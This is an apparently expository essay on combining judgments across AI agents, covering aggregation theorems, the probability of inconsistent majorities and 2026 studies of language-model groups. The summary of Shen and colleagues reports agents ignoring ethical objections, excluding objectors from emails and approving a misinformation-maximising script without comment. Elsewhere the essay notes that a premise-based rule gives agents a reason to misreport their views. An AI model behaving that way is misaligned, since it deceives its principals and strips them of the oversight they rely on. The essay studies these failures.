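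Systematicity requires that the group's answer on a proposition depend only on the agents' answers on that proposition, and that the same function apply to all propositions. Independence keeps only the first requirement, so each proposition x may have its own function fₓ, with x ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) if and only if fₓ(J₁(x), …, Jₙ(x)) = 1. Under independence, a company could require a unanimous vote to delete a database but only a simple majority to conclude that a backup exists.

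Dietrich and List's second theorem replaces systematicity with independence and adds a unanimity principle, under which the group accepts x if every agent does. This principle rules out unendorsed decisions. If no agent accepts a decision d, then every agent accepts "not d", because each has a complete judgment set. The group must then accept "not d", and since it is consistent, it cannot also accept d. A rule that met all the theorem's requirements would therefore decide each question separately and avoid both collective incoherence and unendorsed decisions. Dietrich and List proved that on richly connected agendas, only a dictatorship meets all the requirements.

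An agenda is richly connected if a chain of conditional implications leads from every proposition on it to every other, including the proposition's own negation. One proposition conditionally implies another if the first, together with other propositions on the agenda, implies the second. Those other propositions must be consistent with the first and, separately, with the negation of the second. Dietrich and List call this kind of connectedness path-connectedness, and Nehring and Puppe, who introduced the idea, call it total blockedness.

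Suppose the company in the budget example has to fund exactly two of its three projects, perhaps because it loses any money left over. Given "fund 2", "fund 1" implies "do not fund 3". "Do not fund 3" implies "fund 2", since two projects must go ahead. Given "fund 3", "fund 2" implies "do not fund 1". These steps lead from "fund 1" to "do not fund 1", although no single agent could accept all the assumptions they use. Similar chains connect all six propositions. The test in *Aggregation of binary evaluations* (Dokow and Holzman, 2010) then implies that any rule that votes on each project separately, respects unanimous votes and always funds exactly two projects must always copy the same agent.

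In their proof, Dietrich and List track which coalitions are winning. A coalition of agents is winning for x if the group accepts x whenever exactly those agents accept it.

1. Winning coalitions carry over along the chains. Suppose that C is winning for x, and that x implies y given some background assumptions. Let all agents accept the assumptions, let the members of C accept both x and y, and let everyone else reject both. The group accepts the assumptions because they are unanimous, and x because C is winning. To be consistent it must also accept y, so C is winning for y.
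2. The chains connect every proposition with every other, so the same coalitions win on all of them, including each proposition and its negation. If the members of C accept x and everyone else accepts "not x", the group must accept exactly one of the two. So for every coalition, either it or the agents outside it are winning, and never both.
3. Enlarging a winning coalition leaves it winning, and the overlap of two winning coalitions is winning too. To show the second point, Dietrich and List take a minimal inconsistent set with at least three members and divide the agents so that the two coalitions carry all of the set except one proposition. The group then has to reject that proposition, and the only agents who reject it are those in the overlap.
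4. Repeating this for all winning coalitions leaves a common core, which is itself winning and so cannot be empty. Let d be an agent in the core. Whenever d accepts a proposition, the agents who reject it cannot be a winning coalition, because d is not among them. The group therefore accepts whatever d accepts.

Dokow and Holzman show that the release agenda lacks the chains of implication that this argument needs. "Not tested" implies "do not release", and "do not release" implies "not authorised", given "tested", but no chain leads from a "no" to a "yes". The group can therefore use a veto rule, under which it accepts "tested", "authorised" or "release" only if all the agents accept it, and otherwise accepts its negation. All the agents accept "release" exactly when all accept "tested" and all accept "authorised", so the group never contradicts itself. The rule also treats all agents alike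 and respects unanimous votes.

Nehama (2018) notes in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* that on this agenda every consistent, independent rule that can return either answer to each question is an oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the group answers "yes" to a question if and only if every agent in some fixed set does. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, and the veto rule is the oligarchy that includes every agent. In the release example, under the veto rule, the group concludes that the change is neither tested nor authorised, even though each condition has the support of two of the three reviewers. The group avoids the contradiction by adopting a set of answers that no reviewer gave.

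Nehama also found that allowing small departures from independence and consistency does not open up better rules, on the unrealistic but convenient assumption that every permitted judgment set is equally likely. A rule for this agenda that is close enough to independent and consistent either almost always rejects one of the agenda's two conditions or gives nearly the same results as an oligarchy. The departure this result tolerates shrinks as the number of agents grows.

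An agenda that is not totally blocked may still not allow an attractive rule. Nehring and Puppe warn that the remaining rules may be "almost dictatorial", for example because one agent settles some questions and another settles all the rest. They therefore work out separately which agendas allow rules that treat all members equally.

Dokow and Holzman's result has one further exception, for agendas whose only constraints are on whether the number of "yes" answers to certain questions is odd or even. Suppose agents judge whether log A records a fault, whether log B records a fault, and whether the two logs agree. An agent's answers are consistent exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". Three agents can then use a parity rule, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of them accept it, and always get a consistent result. But if one agent finds a fault in both logs, another only in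 log A and the third only in log B, the parity rule concludes that neither log records a fault, although two agents found one in each. Dokow and Holzman describe this way out as "narrow and unattractive". They proved that a dictatorship is the only rule on an agenda if and only if the agenda is totally blocked and its constraints are not purely of this odd-or-even kind.

Nehring and Puppe exclude parity rules by requiring that extra support for a proposition never turn acceptance into rejection. Under that requirement, whether only dictatorships remain depends only on total blockedness. Filmus (2025), in *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, extended the classification to rules that need not respect unanimous votes. Filmus also found all the independent rules for constraints that depend only on the number of "yes" answers, such as the budget limit, and published the main proofs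 in a form that the program Lean can check.

### Rankings and Arrow's theorem

Groups of agents often have to rank things, such as plans, suppliers or draft answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known impossibility theorem about rankings in 1951. His theorem is a special case of the theorem on dictatorships if we treat "x is better than y" as a proposition that an agent can accept or reject.

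Suppose three agents rank plans A, B and C. Agent 1 ranks them A, B, C; Agent 2 ranks them C, A, B; and Agent 3 ranks them B, C, A.

| | A better than B? | B better than C? | A better than C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent 2 | yes | no | no |
| Agent 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

With the same votes as in the release table, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785. A system that compares the plans two at a time and drops the loser will not detect the cycle, and its choice will depend on the order of the comparisons, because the plan that enters last always wins. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

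The constraint on the agenda here is transitivity, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Written as a clause, it joins three statements, so majority voting is not safe by Grandi's test. Arrow showed that with three or more options, a dictatorship is the only rule that always turns individual rankings into a group ranking, respects unanimous preferences between any two options, and ranks each pair of options only by how the members rank that pair.

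Dietrich and List derive Arrow's theorem by matching its conditions with their own. A complete and consistent set of answers to all the questions "is x better than y?" is exactly a ranking. Arrow's demand that the group rank two options without regard to a third becomes independence, and his condition on unanimous preferences becomes the unanimity principle. They then check that chains of implication connect all the propositions on the agenda. "A is better than B" implies "A is better than C", given "B is better than C". That implies "B is better than C", given "B is better than A", which in turn implies "B is better than A", given "C is better than A". As in the example of the three projects, this chain leads from a proposition to its opposite. Other chains connect the rest, so the dictatorship theorem applies and Arrow's theorem follows.

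This derivation covers rankings without ties. If members may be indifferent between options, Dietrich and List obtain only a slightly weaker version of Arrow's theorem, because their independence and unanimity requirements are then stronger than his. Dokow and Holzman obtained the full version in a later paper that allows members to abstain on some questions.

Deriving judgment aggregation from Arrow's theory is much less promising than the reverse. Dietrich and List suggest that the options would have to be whole judgment sets, and each agent would then have to rank every possible judgment set instead of reporting its own. The reviewers in the release example report what they found about one software change, but they don't rank the reports they consider mistaken.

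### The requirements as design choices

Each requirement corresponds to a choice a developer makes when building a group of agents, even if the developer doesn't think of it in these terms.

| Requirement | A system that meets it | A system that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | handles any permitted answers the agents return | makes the agents discuss the matter until their answers are similar enough for a majority vote |
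| Anonymity | returns the same result if two agents swap their answers | always adopts the judgments of one model |
| Systematicity | uses the same threshold for every question and for both answers | needs more votes to delete a database than to keep it |
| Independence | counts the votes on each question separately | counts votes on the conditions and deduces the decision |
| Unanimity principle | never overrules an answer that all the agents give | may delete a database that every agent wanted to keep |
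| Completeness | answers every question | leaves a question open, or passes it to a person, if too few agents agree |
| Consistency | returns answers that can all be true | records each majority answer even if they clash |

A dictatorship, in the technical sense that one agent's judgments always prevail, is less alarming among software agents than among citizens. If all the agents work for one company, a dictatorship wrongs nobody, and the group is always coherent because the dictator's judgment set always lies in the principal's permissible set. But the other agents' work has no influence on the result. If Agent 1 is the dictator in the release example, the company pays for three reviews and uses only Agent 1's, even though Agent 2 found no approval and Agent 3 found no test results. The objection is stronger with several principals, because the dictator follows only its own principal's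 rules, and its decisions for the group may break the other principals' rules.

List and Pettit suggest a milder arrangement, in which an authority steps in only when the members' votes lead to a contradiction, and the members can appeal its decision. Developers could build this by calling a senior model, or a person, whenever the majority answers break the principal's rule. The arrangement gives up systematicity as well as anonymity, since the authority's power over one question depends on the votes on the others.

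An orchestrating model that reads all the reports and writes the decision is not a dictator in this sense, as long as its decision varies with what the agents report. It violates independence, because a report about testing can change what it concludes about authorisation. The theorems therefore do not rule it out, but they do not guarantee that its answers will be consistent. If it ignores the reports and follows its own view, it is a dictator in practice, whatever its instructions.

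Systematicity is the easiest requirement to give up, because few companies want the same threshold for a harmless finding as for an irreversible action. There are better reasons to keep independence. Nehring and Puppe point out that with it, the result does not depend on the order in which the group takes the questions or on which other questions are on the agenda. Independence also discourages agents from misreporting their views. Endriss and colleagues cite a result that if a rule is independent and never counts extra support against a proposition, an agent that wants the group's answers to match its own on as many questions as possible can never gain by lying.

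When a system deduces its decision from votes on the conditions, an agent that cares mostly about the decision has a reason to lie. In the release example, Agent 2 believes the change is tested but not authorised, and a premise-based rule would release it. If Agent 2 falsely reports that the change is not tested, only Agent 1 still accepts that condition, and the company holds the change back. An agent that lied in this way would no longer be individually aligned, but the rule creates the opportunity to do so.

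## How likely is an inconsistent majority?

The impossibility theorems do not establish how often majority decisions are inconsistent. This frequency is easiest to calculate in the release example when the agents answer at random.

### Three agents answering at random

Suppose each of three agents is equally likely to hold any of the four judgment sets that the company's rule permits (both conditions are met, only the first, only the second, or neither), independently of the others. There are then 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely profiles. The majority is inconsistent only when the agents hold the three judgment sets in the release table, one each. There are six ways to assign those sets to the agents, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9.4%.

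Larger groups have too many profiles to list, but there is a shortcut. The majority contradicts itself when each condition has majority support but fewer than half the agents accept both. If more than half accept both, each condition must also have a majority. The probability of a contradiction is therefore the probability that both conditions pass, minus the probability that a majority accepts both. Let Mₙ(x) be the probability that more than half of n agents accept a proposition, if n is odd and each agent accepts it independently with probability x:

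Mₙ(x) = Σ C(n, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where the sum runs over all k greater than n/2

An agent that answers at random accepts each condition with probability 1/2 and both with probability 1/4, and its answer on one condition gives no clue to its answer on the other. So the probability of a contradiction is

Mₙ(1/2)² − Mₙ(1/4) = 1/4 − Mₙ(1/4)

For three agents this is 16/64 − 10/64 = 6/64, as before. In a large group, about a quarter of the agents accept both conditions, so a majority is extremely unlikely to do so, and the probability of a contradiction approaches 25%.

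These figures match those in List's working paper *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), which became the article *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). List also calculated figures for cases where the four judgment sets are not equally likely. The column headings below give the percentage chance that an agent accepts both conditions, only the first, only the second, or neither.

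| Agents | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 24 / 27 / 25 / 24 | 33 / 33 / 33 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 21.6% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 32.1% | 21.4% | 61.9% |
| 51 | 25.0% | 58.2% | 24.1% | 97.6% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 99.9% | 19.0% | almost 100% |

The probabilities in the first three columns are nearly the same for three agents but differ widely for a thousand. In the second column, an average of 55% of agents accept each condition, but only 30% accept both. As the group grows, its vote shares get closer to these averages, so the majority in a large enough group will almost certainly accept each condition but reject that both hold. In the third column, only 49% accept the second condition, so a large enough group will almost certainly reject it and stay consistent. List proved that, as the group grows, the probability of an inconsistent majority tends to 1 if an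 agent is more likely than not to accept each condition but less likely than not to accept both, and to 0 if any of these inequalities is reversed.

The article also considers the assumption that every tally is equally likely, where a tally records only how many agents hold each judgment set. Three agents can produce 20 different tallies, and only one gives an inconsistent majority, so the probability falls from 9.4% to 5%. Neither assumption describes real reviewers, who are supposed to answer based on evidence.

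### When a larger group does worse

Condorcet, who described the cycle of majorities, also gave the classic argument for trusting majority votes, the Condorcet jury theorem. If a group votes on a question with a correct answer, and each agent independently has the same probability c > 0.5 of being right, then the probability that the majority is right, Mₙ(c), approaches 1 as the number of agents n grows. With c = 0.6, the majority is right 65% of the time with three agents and 98% of the time with 101.

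List applied these assumptions to two linked conditions. Suppose the change really is tested and authorised, and each agent judges each condition correctly with probability c, independently of its judgment on the other. Each agent then accepts both conditions, and so favours release, with probability c². By the jury theorem, a large group almost certainly accepts each condition if c is above 0.5, but almost certainly rejects release if c² is below 0.5 (c below about 0.707). For any c between 0.5 and 0.707, a large group therefore almost certainly contradicts itself.

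With c = 0.6, 36% of agents on average accept both conditions, 24% accept only "tested", 24% accept only "authorised" and 16% accept neither. Each condition has 60% support, yet 64% of agents oppose release. The probability of a contradiction is now Mₙ(c)² − Mₙ(c²). The table shows its values for two levels of accuracy, along with the case in which only one condition is true.

| Agents | Both true, c = 0.6 | Both true, c = 0.8 | Only one true, c = 0.6 |
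|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 11 | 40% | 14% | 16% |
| 51 | 84% | 2% | 7% |
| 101 | 96% | 0.2% | 2% |

When both conditions are true, adding agents with c = 0.6 makes the votes on the conditions more reliable and the vote on release less reliable, because each agent is usually right about a single condition but usually wrong about release. With c = 0.8, 64% of agents accept both conditions, so a large group is consistent and correct. If one of the conditions is false, a large group rejects both that condition and release, which is also consistent. But the probability of an inconsistent majority can rise before it falls as the group grows, so it may not have fallen much for a panel of about a dozen agents, which is a size that a developer might build.

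More conditions make the problem worse. If all k conditions are true, a large group will be consistent only if each agent judges each condition correctly with a probability above the k-th root of 0.5, which is 0.79 for three conditions and 0.93 for ten. Suppose a release checklist has ten items, all of them met, and each agent judges each item correctly 90% of the time. Only 35% of the agents will accept all ten items, so a large group will approve every item but vote against the release.

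For rules with "or", the danger arises when neither condition holds. If a panel must block a release that has a security flaw or a licensing problem, and the release has neither, agents with c = 0.6 will mostly vote to block it, because 64% of them will wrongly find at least one problem. But on each question separately, a majority will find no problem.

List found that majority cycles are much less of a threat to large groups. In List's model, if agents rank three plans and each agent is slightly more likely to put the correct plan first than either of the others, the probability of a cycle tends to 0 as the group grows. However, the same modest competence can lead a large group to contradictory majority judgments on a checklist.

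These results depend on the assumption that an agent's judgments on the two conditions are independent, as List acknowledged. If an agent that is right about one condition is always right about the other, then with c = 0.6, 60% of agents accept both conditions and 40% accept neither, so the votes on the conditions and on release always match. This could happen if the agents differ only in that some have the complete file and the others have an outdated copy.

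### Agents with different tendencies

List's calculations give all the agents the same probabilities, but Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, let each agent have its own. They adapted the smoothed analysis of algorithms, which measures how badly a procedure performs when an adversary chooses the hardest input and random noise then changes it slightly. Here the adversary gives each agent a probability distribution over judgment sets, chosen from a fixed list of distributions. Any combination is allowed, but each agent then draws its judgment set independently. Liu and Xia calculated the highest and lowest probabilities of a contradiction that the adversary's choices can produce.

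They proved that each of these two probabilities can behave in only four ways as the number of agents n grows. The conditions for the highest one are as follows.

| Probability of a contradiction | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | No profile of n agents can produce a contradiction |
| Falls exponentially with n | Every average of the listed distributions is safely consistent |
| Falls in proportion to 1/√n | The conclusion depends on a single condition, with matching voting thresholds, so only ties can cause trouble |
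| Does not fall to 0 | All other cases |

The theorem covers any number of conditions, any rule connecting them to the conclusion, and any voting thresholds. It requires that every combination of answers have a positive probability for every agent.

For the release rule, Liu and Xia give an example in which each agent's judgments follow one of two distributions. In the first, the four judgment sets are equally likely. In the second, an agent accepts neither condition with probability 4% and holds each of the other three sets with probability 32%. However the adversary mixes the two kinds of agent, the probability of a contradiction does not approach zero as the group grows. In another example, every agent accepts both conditions with probability 64% or 70%, and the probability of a contradiction falls exponentially as the group grows. Liu and Xia checked both results by simulation, with a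 million trials for each assignment.

The outcome in a large group therefore depends on the average agent, even if no individual agent resembles it. Imagine a panel with equal numbers of three models. On one case, the first model nearly always accepts both conditions, the second nearly always accepts only "tested" and the third nearly always accepts only "authorised". Each model is very predictable, but on average two thirds of the panel accept each condition and only one third accept both. Adding more copies of each model makes an inconsistent majority more likely.

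Where the probability does not fall to 0, the theorem does not give its size, so it could be 1% or 99%. Liu and Xia point out that there is little data on how often the paradox arises in practice, because courts and similar bodies decide few cases and often keep their members' judgments private.

### Diversity and polarisation

Real decisions often involve more than three propositions. Kopecky and Betz (2024), in *Inconsistent belief aggregation in diverse and polarised groups*, simulated groups of 51 agents voting on 20 propositions. A program generated a network of arguments, each specifying that certain propositions imply another. Every agent had to accept or reject all 20 without violating any argument. The group then voted on each proposition separately, and the program checked whether the result was consistent.

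Kopecky and Betz varied how tightly the arguments constrained the agents. With no arguments, 2²⁰ sets of answers are possible, or about a million. The loosest networks of arguments left 4,096 of these possible, and the tightest left 16. Kopecky and Betz also varied the mix of opinions in two ways, running about 10,700 simulations for each.

They measured diversity with the Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use for species. After sorting the agents into types with similar opinions, they calculated

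1 − Σ (share of agents that belong to type i)²

This is the probability that two agents picked at random, with replacement, belong to different types. It is 0 if all the agents are of one type, 0.5 for two equal camps and 0.8 for five. To measure polarisation, they counted the propositions each pair of agents disagreed on and calculated how much these counts varied. This measure, called dispersion, is highest when the group consists of two camps that disagree with each other on everything and have no disagreements within them.

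| Diversity or dispersion | Inconsistent majorities, by diversity | Inconsistent majorities, by dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 18% | 72% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 56% | 70% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 71% | 21% |

The risk of an inconsistent majority rose steadily with diversity, but it rose and then fell as polarisation increased. Moderately polarised groups faced about as high a risk as the most diverse ones, so the finding that polarisation is harmless applies only to strongly polarised groups.

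Kopecky and Betz attribute the pattern to the number of opinion clusters. In a group with two opposed camps, the larger camp decides every vote, and its members are consistent. A large cluster can have a similar effect even if its members disagree on some questions, because it decides the others consistently. A highly diverse group has many small clusters, so different coalitions decide different propositions, and their decisions may be incompatible. The simplest explanation, that more than half the agents held exactly the same views, applied to only 2% of the simulations that varied diversity and 15% of those that varied polarisation.

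Adding arguments did not help the most diverse groups. In the tightest networks, where only 16 sets of answers were consistent, a clear majority of the highly diverse groups reached an inconsistent result. Each argument rules out some sets of answers for the agents, but it also leaves fewer consistent sets that the group's separate votes could produce.

These percentages don't estimate how often real groups contradict themselves, because Kopecky and Betz deliberately sampled groups across the whole range of diversity. Most groups drawn at random in their model have medium diversity and low polarisation. The networks were also artificial, and the agents answered every question and did not change their minds.

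A different way of combining opinions gives much lower figures. *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) models agents that each hold a theory, meaning a list of the states of the world that the agent considers possible. Each agent revises its theory once by averaging the theories of agents with similar views. The probability that an agent's revised theory was inconsistent was always below 2%, and it fell as the number of agents or issues grew. Unlike agents that must answer yes or no to every question, these agents can leave questions open, and a theory is inconsistent only if it excludes every possible state. With two yes-or-no issues, the revision would have to exclude four states at once, and with three issues, eight.

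### Language models that make the same mistakes

List's calculations and Liu and Xia's theorem assume that agents judge independently once their general tendencies are fixed. But language models often get the same questions wrong. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one correct answer. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. The models had no internet access and answered each question separately.

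The models' accuracy ranged from 58% to 91%, with an average of about 75%. All 15 were right on 95 questions, or 31%, and all were wrong on five. If they had erred independently, all 15 would have been right on only about 1% of the questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random from the three wrong options.

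Shared errors make voting much less useful. Fifteen independent models, each with 75% accuracy, would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The actual vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote did not reveal which one. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, but Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true in comparison with the best model. The vote also gave the weakest models as much weight as the strongest, so shared errors explain only part of the gap between the vote and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

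The questions were not logically linked, so the benchmark does not measure how often models' majorities contradict themselves. The 87% figure also depends on the multiple-choice format. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always give the same answer. For linked propositions, the majority's consistency depends on whether the models get the same propositions wrong, and the 95 unanimous successes and five unanimous failures suggest that they often would.

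A common influence on the agents can make contradictions rarer but the majority less accurate. Suppose 51 agents with c = 0.6 judge a change that is both tested and authorised. If they judge independently, the majority contradicts itself 84% of the time and is right about each condition 93% of the time. Now suppose that in half of all cases a common influence leads all the agents to the same judgment set, which is no more accurate than a single agent's, while in the other half they still judge independently. Contradictions fall to 42%, because they occur only in the independent half. But the majority is now right about each condition only 76% of the time, because in the other half 51 votes carry no more information than one.

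Shared errors can also affect only one condition. If most of the models misread an approval record in the same way, the majority wrongly finds that the change is not authorised and votes against release. The majority's answers are consistent, but the company holds back a change it should have released.

A group made up of copies of one model can still reach contradictory majority decisions. When a developer samples many answers from a model using the same prompt, the draws are independent once the prompt is fixed, so List's result applies to that model's own distribution of answers. If the model returns one judgment set more than half the time, the majority in a large sample will be consistent, though it may be wrong. If the model instead accepts each of two conditions 60% of the time but both only 36% of the time, a larger sample makes a contradiction more likely. The group's consistency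 therefore depends on how reliably the model gives the same answer, which varies with the case and with how much randomness the developer allows.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Manrique and colleagues grouped the 15 models by how often they chose the same answer and found that the groups reflected ability more than developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who wants disagreement on a panel may therefore have to add weaker models, which lowers the average accuracy. Agents that read one another's answers before voting may give even more similar answers.

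The rate of contradictions is a poor measure of a group's quality. A panel of 51 independent agents that are each right 90% of the time about each of two true conditions almost never contradicts itself, but the same is true of a panel of 51 agents that always give the same answers and are right only 60% of the time.

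## What do experiments with groups of language models show?

Groups of language models often behave differently from the same models working alone, and sometimes worse. But as of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of the discursive dilemma, which would have several models judge linked propositions and check whether the majority's answers are consistent. The closest work is the simulation by Kopecky and Betz, whose agents were simple programs rather than language models. Experiments with language models study related failures, most of which have little to do with counting votes.

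### Panels that outvote a correct judge

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of voting, because it records each panel member's vote. Each panel has three language models that check claims against evidence. When the evidence conflicts, a model makes an error if it declares the claim supported or refuted.

In one set-up, the judges could answer only "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Single judges took a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims in AVeriTeC, a collection of fact-checked claims, and three-judge majorities on 88.7%. In a second collection, voting made no clear difference. All three judges took a side on 71% of the conflicting claims in AVeriTeC and 66% in the second collection, so voting mostly reproduced a bias the judges shared.

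When the judges could also answer "conflicting", more of the errors came from the vote itself. In almost half of the remaining errors, one judge gave the correct verdict and the other two outvoted it. A stricter rule, under which the panel takes a side only if no judge answers "conflicting", caught 89.3% of the conflicting claims but lowered accuracy on claims with a clear answer from 78.0% to 67.0%.

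These panels lose information by counting votes, which is visible in the individual votes. But each verdict answers a single question, so it cannot be inconsistent, and two of the three judges endorse it.

### Organisations that score worse than one agent

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. They wrote 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical conduct. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models used in the main experiments.

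In ten of the tasks, a consultancy of AI agents writes a business proposal, and each task draws on a case that a US federal agency brought against a company or person. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%, and it earns the most from poorer and minority customers who keep refinancing their loans. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns email one another, and a communications director writes the proposal. The other two tasks go to software teams, in which a project manager divides the work among coding agents that approve one another's code. One task is to build a news recommender, and the other is to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

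Seven language models graded each proposal for business value and ethics. The ethics scale runs from 1 to 7 and follows Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. In this study, an "aligned" agent is therefore one that behaves in line with the constitution. The software needed no graders, because running it gave results such as the percentage of false articles among its 50 recommendations.

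With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than organisations on the consulting tasks. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals earn high ethics scores. When Shen and colleagues removed refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of it. On a task about growing a social media company, single agents averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

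Language models might reward cautious wording, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know whether a single agent or an organisation had written each proposal, and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model graders on the same proposals. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

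Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed the organisations' worse results to two causes. First, when a manager split a task, constraints it left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents that only made financial projections or searched the web did not. Second, agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents ignored colleagues' ethical objections and then left the objectors off later emails. In the software team, one agent wrote an evaluation script that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the script without mentioning the conflict.

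In one run of the news task, one agent's faulty code led to what looks very much like collective incoherence. The code moved articles up the list if they were likely to be false, while another agent's documentation gave "minimize spread of misinformation" as a goal. False articles made up 88% of the team's recommendations. No vote produced this contradiction, and the ranking code already broke the client's limit of 5% false articles before anyone combined it with the documentation.

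A single agent on the same task recommended 20% false articles, which also breaks the limit. The client also wanted at least five million views, and Shen and colleagues chose software tasks on which no program could meet both the business goal and the ethical one. If both demands count as rules, no option is permissible, and no agent could have been individually aligned in the narrow sense.

For the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues compared each organisation with separate runs of the same model in which one agent saw the whole task, but they did not ask the organisation's members whether they accepted the finished proposal. If all the members had rejected it, the organisation would have made an unendorsed decision. If they had accepted it, the model would have been judging differently in its role than it does alone, and no method of combining judgments could have corrected that.

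The gap also depends on the model. Upgrading from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 cut the ethics gap, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task. On the news task it remained at 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed large gaps. GPT-4.1 showed no overall gap, because its single agents scored as low as its organisations. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that the organisation's structure mattered much less than the model.

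In the transcripts, the gap seems to come from members dropping constraints or giving way to colleagues, and better training could correct both. If vote-counting were the cause, a better model would close the gap only by making the members agree more often.

### Agents that follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied how seeing other agents' opinions affects an agent's own. Each group consists of copies of one model, and each copy supports one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". A program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it the opinions of all the others and prompts it to choose one to support. The agents have no memory between turns. The study covers nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, including a few trivial ones such as pizza and pasta.

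One formula fits nearly all the results. Let m be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. An agent then chooses A with probability

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how far they lean towards A. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

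Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.2. An agent chooses A 69% of the time if it sees the others evenly split, but only 4% of the time if all the others support B. A group that starts with nearly everyone on B can therefore stay there for a long time, with about 94% of the agents supporting B although the model leans towards A. With β = 2, a group can get stuck like this only if h is between about −0.27 and 0.27. If the leaning is stronger, the group moves to the opinion the model leans towards.

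De Marzo and colleagues saw both outcomes with 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. On gender, groups that started evenly split always moved to "gender self-identification", but when 45 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually every group settled on that. On energy, groups always settled on renewable energy, however they started. By the formula, over 60% of the opinion pairs could trap Gemma, compared with about 60% for a version of Gemini and about 30% for a version of ChatGPT. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so they might resist more if they reasoned longer first.

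Outsiders can lastingly change a group's opinion by temporarily adding agents that always support one side. In one experiment, 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification" joined 50 ordinary agents. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the extra agents left. On the topic of energy, even 225 extra agents had no lasting effect.

In this study, an agent is aligned if it supports the opinion its model tends to choose when the others are evenly split. No principal gives the agents instructions, and it is hard to see how a group's choice of pasta could be misaligned. The majority also matches the agents' answers, because nearly every agent in a trapped group supports B when asked. The failure happens when the agents change their answers, before the answers are counted.

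Conformity is easier to call an error when the question has a correct answer. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* tests a representative agent that reads its peers' views and then decides. The agent's accuracy fell when there were more adversarial peers, when the peers were more capable, and when they argued at greater length. *SLMJury* (2026) describes a similar effect among model judges giving yes-or-no verdicts. When judges criticised one another's verdicts, a confident wrong judge could persuade a correct one to change its answer.

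### How many agents take part

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examines how a group's size affects its choice. In each round of the game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they do not. Each agent remembers its last five rounds. The study used four models and eleven pairs of words, many socially sensitive, such as "American" and "Mexican". To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories, then ran the game from those probabilities.

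In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. Single copies of Llama 3.1, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was 60% for 3 agents, 72% for 10, 98% for 100 and nearly 100% for 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

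Group size also mattered in List's calculations, but his agents did not influence one another, while agents in the naming game adapt to one another until nearly all use the same word. Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice, rather than misalignment with human values or intentions. The agents' only task was to match their partners, and in most groups they succeeded.

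### Moral questions

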